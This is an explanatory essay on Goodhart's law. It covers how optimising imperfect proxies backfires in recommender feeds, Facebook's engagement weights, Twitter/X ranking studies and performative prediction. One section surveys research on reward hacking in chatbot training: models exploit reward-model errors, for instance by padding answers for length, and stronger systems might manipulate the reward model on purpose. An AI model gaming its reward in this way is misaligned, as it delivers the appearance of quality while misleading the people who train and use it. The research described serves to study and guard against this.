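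Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest of the four to beat, using Bayes' theorem. Both are right. If we know how large the errors usually are, we can divide each score by five to get an estimate that is right on average, so we no longer expect to be disappointed. If every option's error has the same spread, this correction doesn't change which option wins, so we still miss the best options. But if some scores are more reliable than others, it can lead to a better choice. An option that scores 6 with an error of standard deviation 2 has an expected value of 6/5 = 1.2. One that scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 1 has an expected value of 3/2 = 1.5, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

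If all proxies behaved like this one, optimising harder would sometimes waste effort, but it would never backfire.

### When a few errors are enormous

Normal distributions have light tails, so extreme values are very rare. They are much less rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t.

Suppose an option scores 10. It might be a good option, with a true value of 3 and an error of 7, or an ordinary one, with a true value of 0 and an error of 10. Ordinary options are about 90 times as common as good ones, but with the normal errors above, an error of 7 is 587 times as likely as an error of 10. The option is therefore about 6.5 times (587/90) as likely to be good as ordinary.

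If the likelihood of a large error falls only as 1/E⁴, an error of 7 is just four times as likely as an error of 10, and the ordinary option becomes the better explanation by about 22 to 1. For a score of 100 the odds are about 80 to 1, close to the 90 to 1 we would expect if we had picked an option at random, so we learn almost nothing about true value from the highest scores.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result for scores that equal true value plus error. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to the average of all the options as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit.

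They also show that heavy-tailed errors can undermine a common safeguard, the penalty for moving away from a reference system. Suppose a faulty measure gives some output a score of a million. A system that produces this output once in a hundred thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 10. Unless such errors were very rare to begin with, the system barely moves away from the reference, so the penalty is small.

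Even errors that are small overall can make the result worse as selection gets stronger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated an example in which true values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the heavy-tailed error had a standard deviation only 1/256 as large as that of the true values. As selection grew stronger, the expected true value first rose, then fell sharply back to its average. They also found that if true value has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring items. So if a few videos are vastly better than the rest and the measurement errors are modest, it makes sense to search hard for them.

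Falling back to the average can still be a serious loss, depending on the starting point. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare a system's results with a baseline, which is what people would have had without deploying it. People have often spent years improving that baseline, so an outcome unrelated to their wishes may be far worse. For example, a newspaper that replaced its editors' front page with random articles would lose the benefit of their selection. A robot that knocks over a vase also does worse than the baseline, but Marklund and colleagues call a system catastrophic only if it undoes much of the earlier improvement.

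Results can also be worse than a random choice, but only if the error depends on the true value. Suppose the videos with misleading titles are both the most overestimated and the worst. A service that selects harder will then pick more of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the expected true value falls without limit, though the errors average zero at every level of true value.

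### Leaving something out

A proxy can also fail without any random error, because it omits something that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this with an example about a feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). What they really want to maximise is A + B + C + D, but diversity is costly to measure and well-being is harder still, so they tell the system to maximise A + B. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents by a shared constraint:

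A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

We can put invented numbers into this model by assuming that nothing can fall below zero and that the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy, A + B | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

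At first the optimisation helps, because the feed has too little of A and B. Once A and B each exceed 5, further optimisation lowers the true total, and the loss for each unit gained on the proxy keeps growing. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 but lowers the true total by almost 2.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a system settles, every attribute omitted from its target is at its minimum. If diversity is omitted and some remains, the system can still improve its score by reducing diversity slightly and using the freed attention to raise advertising revenue, so it has not yet settled.

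In the table, the damage is limited because C and D can't fall below zero. Another theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much lower. Suppose that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level we choose, the true total will end up below it if the attribute's minimum is low enough.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the objective never changes, the system fully maximises it, and raising any attribute always uses up shared resources. But an omitted attribute sometimes supports one that the objective includes. For example, Facebook's extra notifications eventually lowered engagement, so software that maximised engagement over a whole year would have had some reason to send fewer. The theorem is most worrying for things that can get worse without ever affecting the measured quantity.

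Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the system leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain, but this is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The second is to revise the objective regularly, each time including the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the largest gain in true value for a given use of the shared resources. In the table, those are A and B at the start, but by the second row all four are equal and the designers should stop. Regular revision works only if the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

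Two economists, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, had analysed a similar problem with employees in 1991. In their model a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. When one task can't be measured at all, the best rate of commission for the other is

b = (v₁ − k × v₂) / (1 + R)

Here v₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of measured work, and v₂ is the value of an extra unit of unmeasured work. The worker gives up k units of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work. R is larger when the measure is noisier or the worker dislikes risk more.

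Suppose an hour of selling is worth £30 to an electronics shop, while an hour of honest advice is worth £40 because customers come back. If each extra hour of selling replaces an hour of advice, then v₁ − k × v₂ = 30 − 40 = −10, so the shop loses £10 for every hour that staff switch to selling. It should therefore pay a fixed salary with no commission, even though sales are easy to count.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing AI systems to writing contracts. In both cases, people have to translate what they want into something they can implement, and they leave things out. But Holmström and Milgrom's solution relies on workers doing a reasonable amount of unrewarded work. A shop assistant on a fixed salary will usually still help customers, but a ranking program gives no weight to diversity unless somebody includes it in the objective or a constraint.

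### Over-optimisation in language models

Researchers have measured these effects most carefully in the language models behind chatbots. During training, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores the chatbot's answers. Engineers then optimise the chatbot to raise this score, which is a proxy for what people prefer.

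The classic experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people about every answer would have been far too expensive, so they treated the scores of one fixed reward model as the truth and called it the "gold" model. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised against those, and watched both scores. They measured optimisation pressure by K, the distance between the optimised system's choices and the original's. As K increased, the gold score at first rose roughly like √K, but then it levelled off and fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the gain in gold score followed the curve

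gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √K

and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is not the penalty mentioned earlier). The gain is highest at d = α/(2β), and any further optimisation makes the answers worse.

The fall shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of two other reward models. In one test, the scores of 16,000 chatbot answers looked approximately normal. They also searched for text with extreme scores, but the text they found scored only modestly higher and was extremely improbable. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. If Gao and colleagues' reward models were similar, the fall more likely happened because the errors depended on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence is common in practice.

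Gao and colleagues explained that if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the chatbot will then produce longer answers that are no better. They didn't expect their experiments to capture adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They therefore advised caution in applying their curves to stronger systems.

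*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the pattern still recurs across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. Making models larger or more capable doesn't reliably reduce or worsen the problem. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one experiment in which more capable agents often got higher proxy rewards and lower true ones, and another in which a model with 6.9 billion adjustable values over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

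More data does help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model as the source of truth. For each of 128 new prompts they generated 8,192 answers and let the trained reward model choose from up to that many. They then recorded the best gold score it reached before over-optimisation set in. In their theory the possible gain is roughly proportional to

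√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons. So K should grow only as fast as log M. Pushing less hard than this wastes some of the data, and pushing harder risks over-optimisation. If we ignore the constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, so 500 times as much data justifies only about twice as much optimisation pressure.

The measured peaks fitted this prediction well. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M accounted for 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two is right for that model, although the square root fitted the larger models better. The fit remained good when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to picking the highest of many normally distributed numbers using noisy comparisons, which is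 close to the example with a million options. But they used software as the judge, and they selected or reweighted existing answers without retraining the chatbot, so people's judgements of a retrained chatbot might follow a different curve.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

A proxy is completely safe if no change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that any useful proxy meeting this standard must rank all possible behaviours in the same order as the true reward. This is too strict to be practical, so designers have to ask how far they can safely optimise an imperfect proxy.

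Even when a proxy correlates highly with the goal, selecting too hard on it can make the result worse. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top half can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and taking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A recommender that picks a few dozen videos out of billions selects far more narrowly than that. Normally distributed, independent errors would need no such limit, so designers need to know what the largest errors look like, but they have the least data on extreme cases.

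An independent check can show when to stop optimising. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished system against human judgements not used in training and on prompts designed to make it fail. The check should concentrate on the items the system ranks highest, because a proxy can be accurate for ordinary videos and badly wrong about those at the top. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a complementary method of training several reward models and using their disagreement to estimate how uncertain a score is. This method can't detect a mistake that all the models share.

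Anything valuable that the objective leaves out needs its own protection if it competes with what the objective includes. Dantzig's cap on bouillon cubes was one such protection, and a minimum level of diversity in a feed would be another. People also need time to notice a mistake and the power to change the objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an extremely capable system that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes. Under the paper's assumptions, the system ends in catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A system that acted at random would be useless but fairly harmless, because it takes skill to change the world on a large scale. The paper also proves that limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces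 valuable results. This theorem is about an idealised optimiser, so the owner of a real feed can't use it to find the right limit.

Finally, the relationship between proxy and goal has to hold even as the system changes its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 simple recommenders and scored them with a test that underestimated how much people's tastes would shift towards what they were shown. The correlation between test score and true satisfaction was 0.8, but the recommender with the highest test score achieved a true satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best recommender.

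## Why do engagement-ranked feeds show people things they say they do not want?

People react to many posts they would rather not have seen, by arguing with them, sharing them in disbelief, or scrolling on long after they meant to stop. A feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions will show some of these posts to people who dislike them. How often this happens depends on how much weight its formula gives each kind of reaction. Outsiders know a lot about the formula Facebook introduced in 2018 because Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, disclosed internal documents to Congress and US financial regulators, and journalists reported on them in 2021.

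### How a quarrel outranks a popular photo

Facebook, like X, ranked posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the weights from an internal December 2017 note. A like counted 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text counted 5, and a "significant" comment counted 30.

Suppose two of a user's friends have posted something, one a photo of her garden and the other an attack on the local mayor. With invented probabilities, the scores look like this:

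| Reaction | Weight | Garden: probability | Garden: points | Mayor: probability | Mayor: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Plain reshare | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 5% | 1.50 |
| Total | | | 0.85 | | 1.95 |

The photo gets twice as many reactions as the other post but less than half the score, and comments account for the whole gap. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant, so "you have no idea what you're talking about" could add as much to the score as a message of congratulation.

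Facebook also multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If friends' reactions count in full and only strangers quarrel about the mayor, the post's score drops to 0.59 and it ranks below the photo. But if a fiercer quarrel raises the chance of a comment to 9%, the post scores 0.95 even among strangers, enough to overtake the photo.

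### Meaningful social interactions

Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. When Mark Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018, he said it would strengthen people's bonds with friends and family and improve their well-being. Research had suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other, and he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. But *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz, describes another motive found in the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

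The team had a little over a month to choose the weights. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. The team also looked at experiments in which some posts received extra likes and others extra comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write after each kind of feedback. So the weights partly reflected what encourages people to post again, rather than what their friends want to read. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that Facebook did not appear to have asked users about the content itself. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a lot of research had gone into the measure and that the company had run three tests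 before launching it.

In some ways the change succeeded. Posts from close friends were more trustworthy and people found them more meaningful, according to one memo. Comments declined more slowly, and more people used Facebook each day. Time spent on Facebook fell according to Hagey and Horwitz but rose according to a 2019 research note that Metz read. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

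That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive material was spreading furthest. A post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had collected 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its articles on animals and self-care got little attention. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked BuzzFeed's links and found that those with more negative comments got more clicks. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

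Political parties had similar complaints. One party in Poland estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but used what worked. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that had turned negative would have reason to blame Facebook. Still, they fit what Facebook staff reported in internal memos, which was that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. The formula rewarded those posts heavily.

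### The fixes Facebook resisted, and one it made

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Other staff later focused on a part of the ranking formula that raised a post's rank if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on it. Early tests showed that weakening this part reduced false content about politics and health, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

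Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked to extend it. According to her memo of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Until then the company could plausibly say that its formula was not doing what it was meant to do, but now its chief executive was treating a possible drop in the formula's own score as a reason not to change it. In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests of a feed that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

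In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), the Washington Post reported that in 2017 Facebook gave all its new emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like, because choosing one took more effort and seemed to show stronger feeling. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the headline because Facebook had never singled out anger. The criticism is fair, and it makes the result look more like an accident. However, one employee asked at the time whether the weight would favour controversial posts. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and "toxic" political posts, but managers turned down several proposals to treat the reactions differently.

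Facebook cut the weight on the angry face from 5 to 4 in 2018, to 1.5 in 2020 and to zero in September of that year. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. That is probably right about the angry face, but users clicked it only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. At 1.5 points each, those clicks contributed about 0.6 billion points, or 1% of what likes contributed. The result is therefore little evidence of whether Facebook could have cut the weight on comments or long chains of reshares without making users less active. Facebook also changed other weights around the same time, and stopped counting comments of a single character, so those changes may explain some of the improvement.

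Another problem was that Facebook had set no upper limit on a post's score. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. When the software identified a post as harmful, Facebook might halve its score, but a post that had scored a billion would still have enough points to reach the top of the feed. Dantzig's diet included bouillon cubes for a similar reason, because his model was also missing an upper limit.

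Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, replied that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to track and limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. But the memos contained a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded outrage and that publishers and political parties had noticed.

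YouTube had changed its proxy for similar reasons in 2012, when it switched from clicks to viewing time. Six years later a Facebook executive told CNN that his company had been slightly overvaluing time and undervaluing interactions, so Facebook was moving away from the kind of measure YouTube had adopted. Both companies were correcting a real fault in the previous measure, and both found new faults in its replacement. YouTube later asked viewers to rate particular videos with stars, but Facebook's survey for MSI covered which kinds of feedback people valued, so it could not show that they disliked the posts that attracted the most feedback.

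### Crisps and salad

A service that cares only about its users could still show them things they say they do not want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a service to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted more.

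Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's welfare. The user looks at one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

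On average, the reflective self enjoys 1/(1 − q) items. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self, which adds an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the welfare from a visit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. With invented values of v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, raising it has these effects:

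| Moreishness, p | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The service sees sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. If it had instead kept p at zero and raised q to 0.95 by finding content that held the reflective self's interest for longer, sessions would have lasted 20 items and welfare would have been 20. The service can't tell from session length whether a user is getting a welfare of 20 or almost none.

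Moreish content can benefit users, because what tempts people is often enjoyable too. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 2 + 0.4p. A small increase in p then benefits the user as long as the gain in value, 0.4/(1 − q), is larger than the added loss from overstaying, W/(1 − p)². The two are equal at p = 0.5, where the user views 11 items and welfare peaks at 11. A service that maximises session length will raise p to about 0.93, where the user views nearly 24 items and welfare is zero.

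This model describes people who stay too long, so it fits late-night videos better than political quarrels, although an angry reply can be just as impulsive. Its prediction that users quit suddenly depends on the optimistic assumption that the reflective self knows exactly how weak-willed it will be. People who underestimate this will keep coming back for sessions they regret without giving the service any warning.

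### Training your own feed

Users can try to correct a feed by ignoring whatever tempts them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how patient they would have to be to succeed. The model has two kinds of item, one more tempting and the other more rewarding. The user decides on reflection whether to open an item, but how long she spends on it depends on impulse. The software maximises engagement and uses her choices to guess what kind of user she is. Other users really do prefer the tempting items, and if there are enough of these users, the software will offer tempting items by default.

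Every time she refuses a tempting item, she gives up some enjoyment now in the hope of a better feed later. When other users' habits dominate the software's guesses, this is worth doing only if she looks further ahead than

B / (B − A)

interactions, where A is her reward from a tempting item and B her reward from the better kind. If A is 8 and B is 10, she has to look more than 5 interactions ahead. If A is 9.5, she needs to look 20 ahead, because the tempting items are nearly good enough. A less patient user gives in, and the software goes on offering her what holds her longest.

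A small button for expressing disinterest makes this easier, even if it costs her a little effort. The horizon becomes

(B − kA + c) / (B − A)

where c is the cost of clicking and k is the time she spends on a rewarding item as a fraction of the time she spends on a tempting one. With A = 8, B = 10, k = 0.5 and c = 1, it falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that users know their own rewards and that the software already understands how each kind of user behaves.

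Negative feedback also works only if the software interprets the click correctly. In 2023 Twitter published a ranking formula that gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet". Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* welcomed this because it let people improve their feeds with a little effort. On Facebook that effort could backfire, since Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged people to use the angry face to show they disliked something when Facebook's formula was treating it as a reason to show them more of the same.

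### Asking people about their own feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a February 2023 test of Twitter's ranking with 806 American users. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each tweet's tone, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

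The results below are differences between the engagement ranking and the chronological one, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
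| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall. The gap between what they got and what they wanted appeared in political content, and even there it was much smaller than the increase in anger. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so they favoured it more clearly in their behaviour than in their answers.

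The comparison with a chronological feed matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. Milli and colleagues show that Twitter's ranking software added more anger than a chronological feed would have shown. But their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged tweets one at a time in a survey, which is not how people usually read a feed. The study measured responses at one point in time, so it could not show whether the ranking changes people's attitudes in the long run.

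For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, chosen to match the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants rated 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, instead of particular posts. The researchers used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed, then checked which of those posts X promoted to the "For You" feed.

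The study measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. The correlation between people's own values and those in posts from accounts they followed averaged 0.30. The correlation between people's values and those X's ranking promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A repeat of the study gave a similar result for Democrats but a very slightly positive one for Republicans, so the mismatch is well supported only for Democrats.

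Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead feeds to show people posts they say they do not want. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to hardly matched their values, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but X's ranking had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, the software may learn to show them more of those posts.

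This explanation is plausible but thinly supported. The analysis of people's own reactions covered 961 reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of those (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs to be tested with an experiment. A change at X may serve as a rough test. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, told X users that angry replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said the company had since multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, but his account fits the theory and suggests that one weight caused much of the harm.

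### Should a feed give people what they say they want?

A person's answers can be misleading too. Someone may tell a researcher that she wants serious news because it sounds better than admitting she prefers celebrity gossip. People's values are an even less reliable guide to what they want to read. A woman who cares about tolerance may have good reasons to read an intolerant post and argue with it, but the study of X would count her reply as a mismatch. Some Facebook staff made a similar point about the angry-face reaction, noting that anger can be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

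Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the reflective self's wishes as the real ones. This is reasonable for crisps, but not every impulse is a mistake. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a 2018 presentation by a Facebook employee, who wrote that the evidence for ranking was "extensive, and nearly universal", because people liked ranked feeds better and used Facebook less as soon as the company switched ranking off. The employee also thought that ranking had devalued friendship, since people could now add friends they didn't care about without any drawback.

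Stated preferences can also favour content that people agree with. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that person most wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's feed did, and about as much towards the other. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds based on values could also become echo chambers, which he called scary.

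Stated preferences don't always favour a person's own group, though. Milli and colleagues discuss an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion instead of party. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party more deliberately than their own race or religion. They also point out that their participants could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. People might welcome polite posts from their political opponents, but those tweets may have included very few.

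## What happens when a recommender learns from behaviour it has changed?

People's tastes can shift while a service is learning them, whether it infers them from clicks or asks about them directly. What someone watches this week depends partly on what the service showed them last week. So each new version of a recommender learns from behaviour that the previous version helped produce.

### Round the loop

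Suppose a video service slightly overestimates how much its viewers like cookery. It puts cookery videos near the top of the page, and people watch more of them, partly because they see them first. The service then trains its next model on those views. The new model predicts even more interest in cookery and moves the videos higher. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from.

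The loop can also hide a mistake. If the model wrongly predicts that a viewer dislikes chess, the service never shows her chess videos, so she never watches any and the model gets no evidence against its prediction.

Some predictions change people's behaviour in ways that make the predictions wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of an app that predicts light traffic on a road, so drivers switch to that road and fill it up. By contrast, a delivery-time prediction can lead to shorter predictions later if couriers hurry to meet it.

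In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that such effects made economic forecasting impossible, because any influential forecast would change the economy it described. Herbert Simon and two other economists found a partial answer in 1954. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal. If the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, its curve runs unbroken from the left edge to the right and must meet the diagonal somewhere. So at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has read it.

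### A stable prediction and a better one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning in an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A model is stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a smaller error, with each model's error measured after it has affected people.

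These can be different models, as an adaptation of their coin-flip example shows. Suppose half of a service's viewers are tennis fans, who would watch a tennis video 70% of the time if the service had no influence on them. The other half would watch it 30% of the time. The service displays videos more prominently to people it expects to watch them, with this effect:

fans' viewing rate = 70% + ¼ × (prediction − 50%)

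The service first predicts that fans will watch 70% of the time, and they watch 75% of the time. It retrains and predicts 75%, and they watch 76.25% of the time. After a few more rounds, the prediction settles at 76.7%, which matches how often fans watch.

| Prediction for fans | Fans' viewing rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 76.7% (stable) | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% (optimal) | 80% | 0.170 |

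The error compares each prediction with what the viewer did, counting 1 for watching and 0 for not watching. A prediction of 90% for the fans is ten points too high, yet it has the smallest error because it makes them behave more alike. The same happens in reverse with the other viewers, whose viewing falls to 20% when the service predicts 10%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of becoming accurate "learning" and "steering". A service learns when it fits its model to people's present behaviour, and it steers when it moves their behaviour towards something easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, so the 90% model may be no better for the viewers.

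Ordinary retraining won't find the 90% model, because at 76.7% all the new data match the old prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. To find the optimum, a company would have to know how people would react to models it has never tried. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives this extra difficulty as one reason researchers often settle for stability.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model close to the best one if people react weakly enough to the model and the error function is well behaved. In the tennis example, each round cuts the remaining gap to a quarter. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best, and one in which retraining settles on the worst possible model.

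This basic theory assumes that a given model always produces the same behaviour, whatever came before it. But real viewers remember what earlier models showed them, and this can affect how they behave. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets behaviour depend on every earlier model and proves that a broad class of learning methods still reaches a kind of stability. However, a system that is stable in this sense can still have changed its users' behaviour in ways they don't want.

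### Celebrities who told people to go to bed

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied this feedback loop on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, to reduce late-night use, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record videos, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep.

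The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. For about a week, it added a small bonus to the ranking scores of the reminder videos for these users between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 recommendations a typical user gets each day. Luo and colleagues then compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 others.

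Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treatment group, and total use rose by 2.18%. In the week after the campaign, late-night use was still 6.9% higher, and in the eighth week it was 3.6% higher. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

These averages include many people who never saw a reminder. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received one, compared with 2.3% of the control group. For people who received a reminder because of the bonus, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93%. That percentage probably exaggerates the change in these people's habits, because the baseline is an average that includes the third of users who never opened the app at those hours.

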